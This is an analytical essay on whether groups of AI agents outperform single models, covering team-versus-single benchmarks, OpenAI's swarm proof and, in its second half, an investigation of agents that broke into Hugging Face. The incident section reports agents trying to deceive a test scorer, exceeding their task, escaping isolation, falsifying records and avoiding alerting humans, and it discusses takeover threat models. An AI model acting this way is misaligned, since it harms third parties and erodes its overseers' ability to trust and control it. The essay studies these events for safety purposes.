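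Companies don't always judge their own models leniently. OpenAI gave Astra its most serious rating, "Critical", which meant delays and restricted access to the model's most advanced abilities. That rating could also help advertise a product like GPT-6 Cyber, whose customers want a model that can break into systems, so a company could be biased towards overstating the danger as well as understating it. But Mozilla's classification of the Firefox flaws and the results from Britain's AI Security Institute don't depend on OpenAI's motives.

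Outside checks became more common towards the end of 2026. On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would examine its models' behaviour, its safeguards and its monitoring from the inside. This could reveal more about danger in use than another capability rating would. The assessors still work under protocols that OpenAI published, and they have no regulatory power to stop a release.

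The companies also decide what to do with the results. On 30 November, a few weeks after METR's findings, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve its successors. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that in the same post he recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days.

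## Can a group of AI agents do more than its best member?

A group of AI agents can do more than its best member when the agents can explore different approaches at once and check the results easily. When each step depends on the one before, groups often do worse than one agent. Some of the apparent gain from teamwork comes only from extra computing, and a single agent given the same amount of computing or a better instruction can often match the group. Whether groups can outperform their best member affects how far to trust the companies' capability thresholds, which rate one model at a time.

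### General ability from narrower agents

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) that artificial general intelligence (AGI) may first appear in a network of agents that each fall short of it. They call such a network a "patchwork AGI". They start from the uneven skills of existing models, which can solve a doctoral-level problem and then fail an easy one. If agents with different strengths can find one another and pass work to each other, the network may have fewer gaps in its abilities than any of its members. They describe a large future network and don't claim that one exists.

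Their example is a financial report. Agent A takes on the job and asks agent B, which can search the web, for market news and company filings. Agent C specialises in reading documents and extracts the revenue and profit figures. Agent D can run code, so it works out the trends. Agent A then combines everything into a summary. The authors conclude that the group can do financial analysis, which no member can do alone.

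The example is weaker evidence of a group ability than it seems, because each agent is mostly just missing a tool. One agent with a search engine, a document reader and a way to run code could write the whole report, and many agents now have all three. The case for a group ability would be stronger if the group still did better than its best member when every member had the same tools.

Tomašev and colleagues also expect specialists because the best general model is too expensive for most jobs, so businesses will choose cheaper models that are good enough. This argument has become less convincing as prices have fallen, since even a cheap model such as GPT-6.1 Terra now meets OpenAI's highest threshold for hacking. Tomašev and colleagues reply that specialised models may remain slightly cheaper, but a slight saving may not cover the cost of coordinating several of them. OpenAI's swarms have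 consisted mostly of copies of one strong model.

According to the paper, AI agents will probably coordinate better than people, because they can exchange a lot of text very quickly and copies of one model are less likely to have conflicting aims. A coordinating agent can in principle deal with every member directly, so a large group needs fewer layers of management than a company. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and a coordinator reading a thousand reports has to fit them into a limited working memory.

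People could also be part of the network. Tomašev and colleagues say it would still be a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if the agents set the objectives, coordinated the work, and hired people only for narrow expert tasks or physical jobs. Without that limit the idea might seem trivial, since a group that includes people can obviously do what people can do. A courier who delivers a parcel for such a network has no more say in its plans than in those of an ordinary employer.

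### How would anyone recognise it?

A patchwork AGI might emerge without anyone noticing, because there would be no single new model to test. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for these signs:

- The network routinely solves tasks that no member can solve alone, in enough different fields to count as general.
- The hardest task that any coalition of agents can manage keeps getting harder, and new collaborations keep producing new abilities.
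- The pattern of who interacts with whom settles into stable, busy clusters, which the authors call "intelligence cores".

To show that no member can solve a task alone, a tester would have to give each member many attempts at it, with the network's tools and computing budget. After a single attempt, it is easy to mistake luck for a new ability. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) compared coding agents that could run helpers side by side with agents that worked through the steps in order. On one benchmark, Claude Code solved four tasks only with parallel helpers and none only without them. If neither method were better, all four tasks would favour the helpers about 6 per cent of the time. On another benchmark, Codex solved nine tasks only with helpers and nine others only without them. Chance alone would produce the same split, on average, across 36 tasks that each method solves half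 the time.

The word "routinely" rules out lucky successes, but it can also make greater reliability look like greater ability. In *Local Work, Global Progress* (2026), agents planned routes for nine robots. A team reached the target score in all 20 runs, and a single agent in 16. That difference could easily be chance, and even if it is real, the single agent could do the task too. The criterion also needs a minimum number of fields, which Tomašev and colleagues don't specify. A network that excelled at ten kinds of programming might look general to someone who counted each kind as a separate field.

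The difficulty of the hardest task a coalition can complete could be measured by how long a skilled person would need for it. But this measure would rise whenever the members improved, even if working together added nothing. If coalitions and the best single agent both go from ten-hour tasks to twenty-hour tasks, the network has gained no ability of its own. It is therefore more useful to measure the gap between the best coalition and the best single agent.

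To find clusters, an observer would record messages between agents and look for groups that stay in close contact for weeks. But two agents that keep thanking each other would also look like a cluster, and the observer would miss agents that coordinate through a shared file or without any messages, as pricing programs do when they keep prices high. Riedl's synergy measure avoids this problem by using outcomes, although it gives identical copies a low score. Of the three signs, the pattern of interaction seems the weakest evidence of ability, but it may be the easiest to monitor and could show where to test.

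### A hundred tries at 3 per cent

A group can also succeed through repetition, without any coordination. Suppose an agent has a 3 per cent chance of completing a task. If 100 copies try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

The group then has to find the successful attempt. If it picks one at random, it is right only 3 per cent of the time. An imperfect checker may not help enough. If it passes every right answer and one wrong answer in twenty, then out of 100 attempts it would pass, on average, three right answers and about five wrong ones. A ten-year business strategy can't be checked quickly, but mathematics and hacking have unusually good checkers, because a program can verify a formal proof and an attacker can see whether a break-in worked.

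The attempts also have to be independent. A model may score 3 per cent on a set of 100 tasks because it always solves the same three and never solves the rest. In that case, 100 tries at each task are no better than one.

A successful attack harms its victim whether the attackers cooperated or just kept trying, so repeated attempts matter when we assess how dangerous a model is. A tester can measure their effect without a group by running one model 100 times and counting the successes.

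### One agent with the same budget

Ten agents may beat one because they used ten times as much computing. A fair comparison gives the single agent the same budget as the whole group, in money, tokens or calls to the model. Giving both sides the same amount of time doesn't equalize their budgets, because ten agents working for an hour do ten hours of work between them.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, made the broadest comparison of this kind. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, alone and in four kinds of team of up to four agents. In some teams the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers together. In others they debated, reported to a coordinator, or did both. Everyone had the same tools. These are the average success rates on five of the six sets:

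| Tasks | One agent | Worst kind of team | Best kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | 21% | 35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 56% | 66% |
| Fixing software faults | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 35% |

Teams produced an average loss of 0.3 per cent across all the tasks and kinds of team, but the results included a relative gain of 81 per cent in finance and a loss of 70 per cent in Minecraft.

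The agents' logs show why. To make a diorite wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, put six blocks of diorite in place and crafted the wall. A team assigned the recipe lookup to one agent and the crafting to another, while a third checked an inventory that everyone could already see. In finance, three agents could investigate news, official filings and business operations at the same time, and a coordinator combined what they found. The finance task closely resembles the example in *Distributional AGI Safety*, and the team did better on it even though every member had all the tools.

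However, the budgets may not have been equal. Kim and colleagues gave teams and single agents the same maximum number of steps, but report that teams used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens to reach the same performance.

They also suggest that adding agents lowers performance once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 per cent of the time, because there is less left to gain and coordination still has overhead. This is only a rough guide. Single agents succeeded at well over 45 per cent of office tasks, yet the best kind of team did slightly better. On a set of command-line tasks, single agents succeeded only 34 per cent of the time, but teams with a coordinator did worse, at 28 per cent. The strongest OpenAI model in the study was GPT-5, from August 2025, so the threshold may differ for newer models.

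Smaller comparisons have given mixed results. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) compared a team with a single agent on 134 simulated household tasks. With equal computing, the team's success rate was 1.5 percentage points higher, a difference well within the range of chance. Even with two to three times the computing, the team only tied. In *SwarmBench* (2026), a single agent improved on most of the four kinds of task when given the swarm's computing budget, but the swarm still did better on three of the four. Part of the swarm's advantage may have come from its coordinator's access to helper models with different strengths.

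Teams may also do better when the information they need is hard to find. The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute* reports that structured teams outperformed single agents on badly corrupted text, because dividing the work helped them pick out what was relevant. Weaker models benefited more from teams. The study covered only reasoning about text.

### When one sentence replaces a team

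Sometimes a team only brings out an ability its members already have. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) compared OpenAI's models building whole programs alone with the same models allowed to delegate to helpers. On randomly chosen tasks, the programs built with helpers passed only about 1 to 5 percentage points more of the hidden tests, and the runs cost 2.6 to 3.8 times as much. At equal cost, the single agent did as well or better.

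On hard tasks the difference could be much larger. One task was to rebuild a database tool called atlas, with a working copy of the original to compare against. A single GPT-5.6 Sol agent stopped with a program that passed 47 per cent of the hidden tests. With helpers, it reached 77 per cent. Lyu and colleagues then gave a single agent one added instruction, to explore the original thoroughly before writing anything and to check its own program against the original. That agent reached 75 per cent for a fraction of the cost. The first agent was capable of doing most of the work but had stopped checking too soon.

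The advantage also shrank as the models improved. GPT-6.1 Sol, a later model, reached 88 per cent on atlas by itself, and helpers added only 2 points. The next model may therefore be able to do alone what now takes a group. Testing groups would then be useful even if they had no lasting advantage, because it could give warning of an ability some months before a single model has it.

Helpers did have other benefits. When the researchers made agents keep working for up to 20 hours of agent time, a single agent tended to make small edits to the same code without improving it much. A series of new sessions, each starting with the previous session's code but not its conversation, made faster early progress. Teams also divided their programs into more files, which helped on one task where the single agent had put nearly everything in one file. *SwarmResearch* (Virk, Edds and colleagues, 2026) describes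 a similar habit in long-running agents, which settle on one approach and miss better ones.

The comparison with "one agent" is less clear when a series of sessions pass on their code. The series usually counts as a single agent because only one session runs at a time, but it could equally be described as a team working in shifts. Which description is right hardly matters to someone who wants to know what a model can do, as long as the test includes restarts.

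### What sharing adds

*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that cooperation adds something beyond repeated attempts. The researchers gave a small model, Qwen3.8-27B, 12 tasks that a program could score, and each agent worked for 12 hours. Agents in a team had no manager or fixed roles. They worked in separate workspaces but shared a forum where they could post notes.

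On a machine-learning task scored out of 100, one agent averaged 52.1. Taking the best of ten separate agents raised the average by 17 points, to 69.1. A team of ten averaged 79.0, so sharing notes added about 10 points with the same amount of computing. Teams of ten beat the best of ten separate agents on eight of the 12 tasks.

Using the same budget to run one agent for longer helped much less. When one agent worked for 12 hours instead of six, its average rose only from 52.0 to 52.7. Two agents that shared notes for six hours gained 5.4 points.

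With 100 agents, the best choice was usually several small teams. Wang and colleagues explain this with a simple formula. If scores follow a normal distribution with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, the expected best of *N* independent samples is

*μ* + *σa*,

where *a* is about 1.54 for ten samples and 2.51 for 100. On the machine-learning task, separate agents had a mean of 52.1 and a standard deviation of 11.8, and teams of ten had a mean of 79.0 and a standard deviation of 8.5. The formula therefore predicts

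52.1 + (11.8 × 2.51) ≈ 82

for the best of 100 separate agents, and

79.0 + (8.5 × 1.54) ≈ 92

for the best of ten teams. A single team of 100 is only one sample, so it gets no benefit from luck and depends entirely on its average.

Ten teams of ten beat 100 separate agents on ten of the 12 tasks. They also beat one team of 100 on all four tasks where the researchers tested one. Their advantage over separate agents was greatest on tasks where separate agents rarely got far. When the task was to turn a difficult mathematical proof into a form a computer could check, the best of 100 separate agents scored 19.0 out of 100 and the best of ten teams scored 54.8. The formula is only approximate, because many of the real scores were far from normally distributed, and it predicted the wrong winner on three tasks.

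Teams in which one agent assigned the work did worse than teams without a coordinator, so the results also count against the idea that a coordinator makes AI groups efficient. But in the finance tests by Kim and colleagues, teams with a coordinator did best, perhaps because a financial report divides naturally into sections that then have to be combined.

One of the 12 tasks, taken from the benchmark ExploitBench, was to attack a web browser. On a scale from 0 to 16, one Qwen agent averaged 3.75 and a team of ten averaged 5.40. Working as a team improved a dangerous ability, but a stronger model makes a far bigger difference. OpenAI's Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench.

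Teams can sometimes make up for a weaker model, though. At the same cost as five GPT-5.6 Sol agents, teams of the small model did better on four of the eight tasks the researchers compared. A safety test of the small model alone would have missed this.

### Ten thousand agents and one proof

OpenAI now trains some of its models to work in groups. The newsletter Understanding AI reports how Noam Brown, who researches this at the company, described the training. Models sometimes share an environment with other agents, have tools to message them, and are encouraged to reach objectives together. Brown said the training was very difficult. Earlier models had learned to reason alone, and messages from other agents disrupted their work.

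The best-known result came in September 2026, when OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that a group of about 10,000 agents had solved a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. Mathematicians had wanted to know for some 90 years whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. The agents showed that it can by constructing a vortex that spirals inward and gets longer and thinner under a smooth outside force.

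OpenAI describes the work roughly as follows:

1. On 1 September, staff set groups of agents to work on all the open Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million prize, and on some easier ones. For the fluid problem, they asked some groups for a proof that flows stay smooth and others for a disproof.
2. Nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours. Staff then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them this solution.
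3. Staff encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others.
4. The agents found their answer about 88 hours after the start. GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and to verify it.

A Lean check leaves little room for mistakes in the reasoning, provided that the formal statement matches the original problem, which people still have to confirm. OpenAI published the paper and the Lean proof so that outsiders could examine them. Science News' *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy* reported that Lean had confirmed the solution but that mathematicians were still working through the 166-page paper. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium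 Prize Problems* treated the problem as solved. OpenAI said it did not intend to claim the prize.

Even if the proof is correct, it doesn't show that the group could do something its best member could not. Nobody has published a run in which one agent, or even 1,000, tried the same problem. According to Understanding AI, Brown said he had no evidence that 10,000 agents were necessary, because such runs are too expensive to repeat for comparison. He gave the multi-agent method less than 10 per cent of the credit and said the main reason for the result was a very powerful model. The company also switched the agents to a version of that model with further training during the run.

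Executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The software developer Simon Willison calculated that the tokens used on all the problems would have cost $15 million at Astra's public price. About 43 per cent of those tokens, worth roughly $6.5 million, went on Navier–Stokes.

If 10,000 agents ran for the full 88 hours, they worked for a total of about 100 years. One agent might have needed much less time, because large groups waste effort. Economists often assume that *n* workers finish a job *n*^λ times as fast as one, where λ is 1 if they never get in one another's way. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, puts λ between 0.5 and 0.7 for swarms of GPT-5.6 Sol. At those values, 10,000 agents would work about 100 to 630 times as fast as one, so a single agent would need between one and six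 years to match their 88 hours. This estimate is rough at best, because OpenAI used a different model and a lone agent might get stuck on one approach. Getting a result in four days instead of a year or more is still important, especially if the task is an attack that defenders could otherwise prepare for.

People also helped the agents a good deal by choosing the problems, moving the agents and passing ideas between groups. This is the opposite of Tomašev and colleagues' weaker case, in which the agents would set the objectives and people would do the narrow jobs. The agents sent 2.7 million messages while solving the problem, but that was only about three an hour each.

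OpenAI started working on the problem after hearing rumours that other people had solved two of the prize problems. One rumour turned out to be about Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had solved a version of the problem without viscosity. OpenAI says its researchers and agents did not see their work before it was public. It cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely. Even a false rumour may have helped, because it led the company to spend millions of dollars on a problem it might otherwise have left alone.

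### What would tests of single models miss?

Tests of single models are most likely to miss a group's ability when an individual agent rarely succeeds at a task, several approaches are worth trying, and a reliable check shows which one worked. Hacking (as in the agents' break-in at Hugging Face), formal mathematics and making software run faster all meet these conditions. Groups also do better on research that divides into separate topics, as the financial tests show, even though it is harder to check.

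Groups add much less to tasks whose steps must be done in order or whose results are slow and expensive to check. Making a biological weapon involves both problems. A hundred agents could search the literature faster than one and might suggest more designs, but only laboratory work would show which designs worked. A bad design that looks convincing could also spread through the group as agents build on one another's notes.

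It is less certain whether groups can ever do things that a single agent could not do with unlimited time. Understanding AI reports that in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5, 100 agents were well ahead after two hours, but groups of 10 or 30 caught up given more time. This suggests that the extra agents mainly made the work faster. The newsletter also describes a paper by researchers at Microsoft and Berkeley in which teams scored higher than individuals that had plenty of time, and only the team finished one of the tasks. These results are compatible if the first few agents add new approaches and the rest mostly repeat them. Anthropic also found that the largest improvement came from going from one agent to ten.

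If that pattern holds for dangerous abilities, a developer could find most of what a single-model test misses without running thousands of agents. It could compare one agent, the best of ten separate agents and a team of ten, and give the single agent restarts and clear instructions to check its work. In the study by Lyu and colleagues, a long run with a team cost about $500 on average, a small expense for a company deciding whether to release a model.

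## Did the AI agents that attacked Hugging Face act as one dangerous intelligence?

The AI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 acted like one agent part of the time. Many of them pooled what they knew, divided the work and took risks for one another, but they also interfered with one another and paid attention to their own tasks. They were dangerous, since they broke into a real company, but OpenAI had turned off some of its protections for a test.

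The fullest account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. Both organizations are AI safety nonprofits.

### What happened

OpenAI was running its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking puzzles. Each puzzle gives an agent software with a known flaw, which the agent has to use to retrieve hidden data. The benchmark's makers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the puzzles are impossible, because the flaw doesn't lead to the data. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone.

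On 8 July, an agent with an impossible puzzle found that it could leave messages where other agents would see them, and it asked for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

The agents soon worked out how to produce the right answer to any puzzle. But they had read the paper describing the benchmark, and they believed the scorer would also check how they got the answer. Hundreds of them therefore looked for ways to deceive it, and some thought Hugging Face might hold clues about how the scorer worked.

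On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. Early the next morning, it also found a way to read data from the company's servers. About 700 agents eventually joined the attack, and they reached private database records and repositories before Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

The agents were wrong about the scorer. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI's version of the test didn't check the agents' methods, so any agent could have passed by submitting the answer it already had.

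### How much the investigators could see

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They and the company agreed to limit the investigation to seven questions and a range of dates, which excluded how well the safeguards had worked and how far the break-in went. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, but Wijk and colleagues state that, apart from the removals they note in the text, it cut nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing from OpenAI. They admit that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in affected some of their drafting choices, though they stand by their conclusions. Platformer points out that OpenAI didn't have to make this level of detail public.

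A more serious limit is that AI did much of the analysis. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. About 5 per cent of the attacking agents ran on that same model, and the rest ran on an internal research model. GPT-5.6 Sol made mistakes that the investigators didn't notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. The investigators warn that it may have made the agents look better coordinated than they were. The number of messages is therefore much stronger evidence than any account of why the agents sent them.

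The transcripts also came almost entirely from agents that had used the message board. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, so at most about one in eight used it. The transcripts therefore probably overstate how inclined the agents as a whole were to communicate with each other.

### One agent or many?

The agents had similar aims. Of 100 that joined the attack in its busiest hour, GPT-5.6 Sol found that 97 had shown an interest in the scorer, and it judged this to be the main motive of about 60. Most of the others mainly wanted puzzle solutions or records of earlier attempts. Nearly all these agents were copies of one model, and most had the same kind of problem. But similar aims don't make a group one agent, just as traders who all want a profit aren't one agent.

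A better test is whether the group changed course when the consequences of its actions changed. Nobody can rerun the attack, because OpenAI has deactivated the internal model. However, something close to a natural experiment happened on 11 July, when an agent showed that it could read data from Hugging Face's servers. Before this, about 20 per cent of the message board's established users were taking part in the attack. Within hours, the figure was over 90 per cent of 533 agents.

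The agents responded quickly, but each could have switched for its own reasons, as shoppers do when a shop cuts its prices. Stronger evidence that they acted as one comes from actions that helped the group but not the agent that took them. Several agents ran experiments that might end their own runs, so that others could learn from the result. One had a very large budget left and hesitated, then reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

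The first half of that remark weakens the case that the agents sacrificed themselves. Many of the volunteers thought they were giving up very little, because they believed they had already spoiled their chances by looking at the answer. The agent that first suggested one kind of risky experiment had a better chance of passing, and it cancelled its own version minutes before finishing because the risk to its task seemed too high. Still, the agents were more generous than traders would be. Wijk and colleagues noticed no free-riding and found only a few cases of agents trading help for help.

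The group also had something like a manager, an agent that sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. The recipients often passed parts of the work on, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work that began with this coordinator. But other agents led the attack on Hugging Face. The coordinator joined in to look for a link to the puzzles, and seemed to stop looking when its helpers found none. It also reported "too many duplicate efforts".

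The group made some decisions by following rules rather than a leader. An agent could claim ownership of a shared file, tell the others to wait, or veto a plan. In one case, while the group was breaking into a company, an agent with access to somebody's email account wanted to write to the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It asked the board for consent, another agent objected that this would be social engineering (tricking a person into helping), and the first agent dropped the idea.

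A rule that lets one member stop a plan can produce a decision most members would have voted against, which is some evidence that the group had judgements of its own. But the agents applied their rules unevenly. One announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when nobody replied. Another told everyone to wait, then found that someone had overwritten its files.

After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some agents began signing important messages with cryptographic keys. At least 19 agents published keys, and they sent 429 signed messages. However, at least one agent seems to have obeyed a signed order without checking the signature.

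One agent decided that the attack was malicious and stayed out. War on the Rocks' *Humanity’s Promethean Gap with AI* reports that some agents refused to take part in what one of them called "clearly infrastructure hacking".

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all 11 that GPT-5.6 Sol had ranked as the attack's main coordinators. The investigators don't know why, but suspect that something outside the group ended their runs. Activity then fell sharply. The loss of the coordinators may not explain the fall, because many ordinary members stopped at the same time and the attack had found nothing useful about the scorer. The remaining agents still gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's internal systems on 13 July, partly under a new coordinator.

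Groups like this one also kept forming. OpenAI's agents had been improvising message boards in training since May. On 6 July the company replaced the system that held an earlier board, which erased the board's messages, but by 8 July new agents had set up two more boards. This looks like what Critch called a robust agent-agnostic process, in which the same thing happens whichever agents carry it out. Such a process need not be an agent itself, and the evidence as a whole fits a loosely run organisation better than a single mind.

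### What did the group add?

Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached several results that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. The clearest example is how the group learned about the scoring. An agent's run normally ends when it hands in its answer, so it never learns how the scoring works. Some agents arranged for a little information about this to reach the others after their own runs had ended. In the most successful attempt, perhaps a dozen agents helped one volunteer prepare, and the group learned part of the command that started the scorer.

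No agent could have done this in one run, but a single agent that could restart and read its own earlier notes might have learned the same thing over several runs. The investigators also say that, without further experiments, it is hard to know how difficult these results were to achieve, or how much of the cooperation helped the agents rather than distracting them. Nobody tested one agent with the group's whole computing budget, which would show whether the network could do something its members could not.

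The break-in itself depended heavily on individual agents. One agent found both the credentials and the way to read data, and another later ran its own programs on Hugging Face's servers. Having many agents helps a great deal with this kind of discovery, because only one of them has to make it.

One agent's discovery then reached all the others through the message board. The agents took about 11 hours to get from reading data to running programs on the servers, with hundreds of them trying different routes. When one agent tried a dangerous experiment and didn't report back, within about ten minutes others were using the board to warn everybody not to repeat it.

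Sharing information didn't correct the group's biggest mistake, which was trying to defeat a check that didn't exist. The agents never found a general way past the scorer during the period the investigators studied, and some warned newcomers not to look at the answer in case seeing it disqualified them. Understanding AI suggests that swarms may be prone to groupthink, and this is a good example. Twelve hundred agents with different training might have included a few that doubted the check was real.

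### Dangerous under which conditions?

The harm was real, because Hugging Face had not agreed to be part of a test. The agents also took over a computing environment that another company's customer was renting. But the conditions were unusual, since OpenAI had deliberately switched off the filters that normally block hacking requests to GPT-5.6 Sol, and it did not intend to release the internal model. Wijk and colleagues think the filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, though they did not test this.

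In CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm," and why is it giving tech experts nightmares?*, the AI safety researcher David Krueger compares the agents to prisoners whose guards have taken off their handcuffs for a test. Because some safeguards had been removed, the attack is mainly evidence of the danger the agents pose without them. But OpenAI had kept another safeguard in place, which was meant to isolate the agents from one another and from Hugging Face, and it failed.

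The safeguards also failed after a warning. On 4 July the agents' activity caused an outage, and OpenAI paused some evaluations while it investigated. It fixed the weakness it had found, replaced the affected system and approved new experiments on 7 July. The next day the agents were leaving one another messages again. The incident is therefore also evidence that the agents were dangerous even with safeguards, at least the ones OpenAI was relying on that week. It is little evidence of the risk to someone using ChatGPT, who would be dealing with a different model and with the filters on.

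The agents wanted to pass a test, and there is no sign that they wanted to damage Hugging Face or gain lasting power. This narrow aim probably limited the harm. One agent found that it could delete or restart the company's machines and held back for ethical reasons, although it continued with other parts of the attack. But the agents still went beyond their task, and many recognised this. One explained why it would carry on anyway: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

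Companies and bureaucracies have often done less harm than they might have because some of the people in them refused to take part or told someone outside. This check was very weak among the agents. In about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators' search found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none of them did.

The agents also tried to falsify the records of what they had done. At least 20 per cent were clearly interested in doing so, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained faked entries, all of them small tests as far as the investigators could tell. The agents were nearly always trying to fool the scorer rather than people. But people use the same records to supervise the agents, so more effective falsification would weaken human oversight whatever its purpose.

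On Stix and colleagues' scale, the attack on Hugging Face was closest to a deviation, because the company could end it by shutting the agents out. OpenAI has said that its agents went on to compromise more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, so the incident as a whole was harder to contain.

### Hive, tribe or bad security?

CBS News also quotes Krueger's comparison of the agents to a bee colony, which has a hive mind or "may even be better viewed as having one single mind". Worker bees gain little by competing with one another because they are close relatives and mostly don't breed, and copies of one model may likewise have little reason to compete. Unlike the bees, though, the agents had private tests to pass, which affected how much they would risk for the group.

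In *Minsky’s Society of Mind & The OpenAI — Hugging Face Hack*, the science writer Anil Ananthaswamy (2026) recalls the computer scientist Marvin Minsky's theory that a mind is a society of small processes, none of which can think. He uses the theory to introduce the subject and doesn't claim that the agents formed a mind. He also describes termites a few millimetres long that build nests six or seven metres high, and research which found that simple agents following simple rules can be mathematically equivalent to one larger agent. These examples show that a group can do far more than its members can alone. They are less useful for explaining this attack, because each agent could already write software and plan a break-in.

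Michael Morris, who studies the psychology of groups, thinks "swarm" is the wrong word. In *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, Morris (2026) says members of a swarm only react to their neighbours, as birds in a flock do, whereas a tribe has shared norms, ideals worth a sacrifice and institutions that outlast its members. The vetoes, risky experiments and signatures fit the description of a tribe well. Agents that arrived after 13 July also found the message board and started signing, so some of the group's habits outlasted its first members.

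Writing "we" doesn't require consciousness, so Morris goes too far when he says that the agents were becoming conscious of themselves as a community. He also says that this behaviour emerged spontaneously. The agents did organise themselves without instructions, but OpenAI had trained some of its models to work together, and one of its researchers told the investigators that such training might explain why these agents took orders from one another.

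Bariach and Law (2026) argue in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* that building well-behaved models one at a time isn't enough, and that safety will depend on the environment the agents share. The incident supports this, because the agents could not have cooperated without a system that let them leave messages. But OpenAI had just replaced that system, and the agents found a new way to use it, so changing the environment may work only if the models are also less inclined to look for workarounds.

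Others have objected to this whole style of description. According to Mint's *Thinking of AI agents as digital humans is convenient*, the strongest reaction was to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who wrote of the rise and fall of agent "civilisations". The newsletter Contraptions describes the opposite view, that this was an ordinary security failure, with exposed credentials, excessive privileges and an irresponsible test. That is a fair account of how the agents got in, but it doesn't explain why hundreds of programs that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were working together once inside.

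Cal Newport's *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?* argues more specifically that a model's written reasoning may sound plausible but have little to do with how it reached its decision. This casts doubt on claims about the agents' motives, including the talk of sacrifice. It matters less for claims about what the agents did, such as obeying a veto or joining the attack, because the investigators can see those actions without relying on an explanation.

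In *AI agents are self-enacting storybooks of human culture*, Farrell and Shalizi describe such agents as stored human culture that can act out its own stories. On this view, an agent may talk about the "collective" because it learned from people who wrote about hives and heroes. This could well be true, but the agents still broke in. *When Models Identify as a Swarm* notes that the word "swarm" suggests both collective intelligence and stupid or destructive behaviour, so it may matter that the agents called themselves one. Researchers could test whether the name matters by giving similar groups of agents different names and comparing what they do.

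Cotra, speaking for herself and not METR, has called the incident a major warning shot and perhaps the last clear one. Six months earlier, the cheating that companies had made public typically involved single agents editing a test or looking up its answers. She thinks another jump of the same size could lead agents to set up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company, and in August she expected them to be capable of this within about six months. They might then recruit newer models and gradually take control of the company's work. Redwood Research argues that even agents with short-sighted aims could make a later takeover easier, for example by damaging security systems or spreading bad habits to future models.

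Cheating on a test is a long way from running a secret operation for months. These agents mostly had a few days to run, hardly tried to hide from people, and lost most of their coordinators at once. But no one designed them to work as a group of 1,200, and the people in charge did not know they were doing so.
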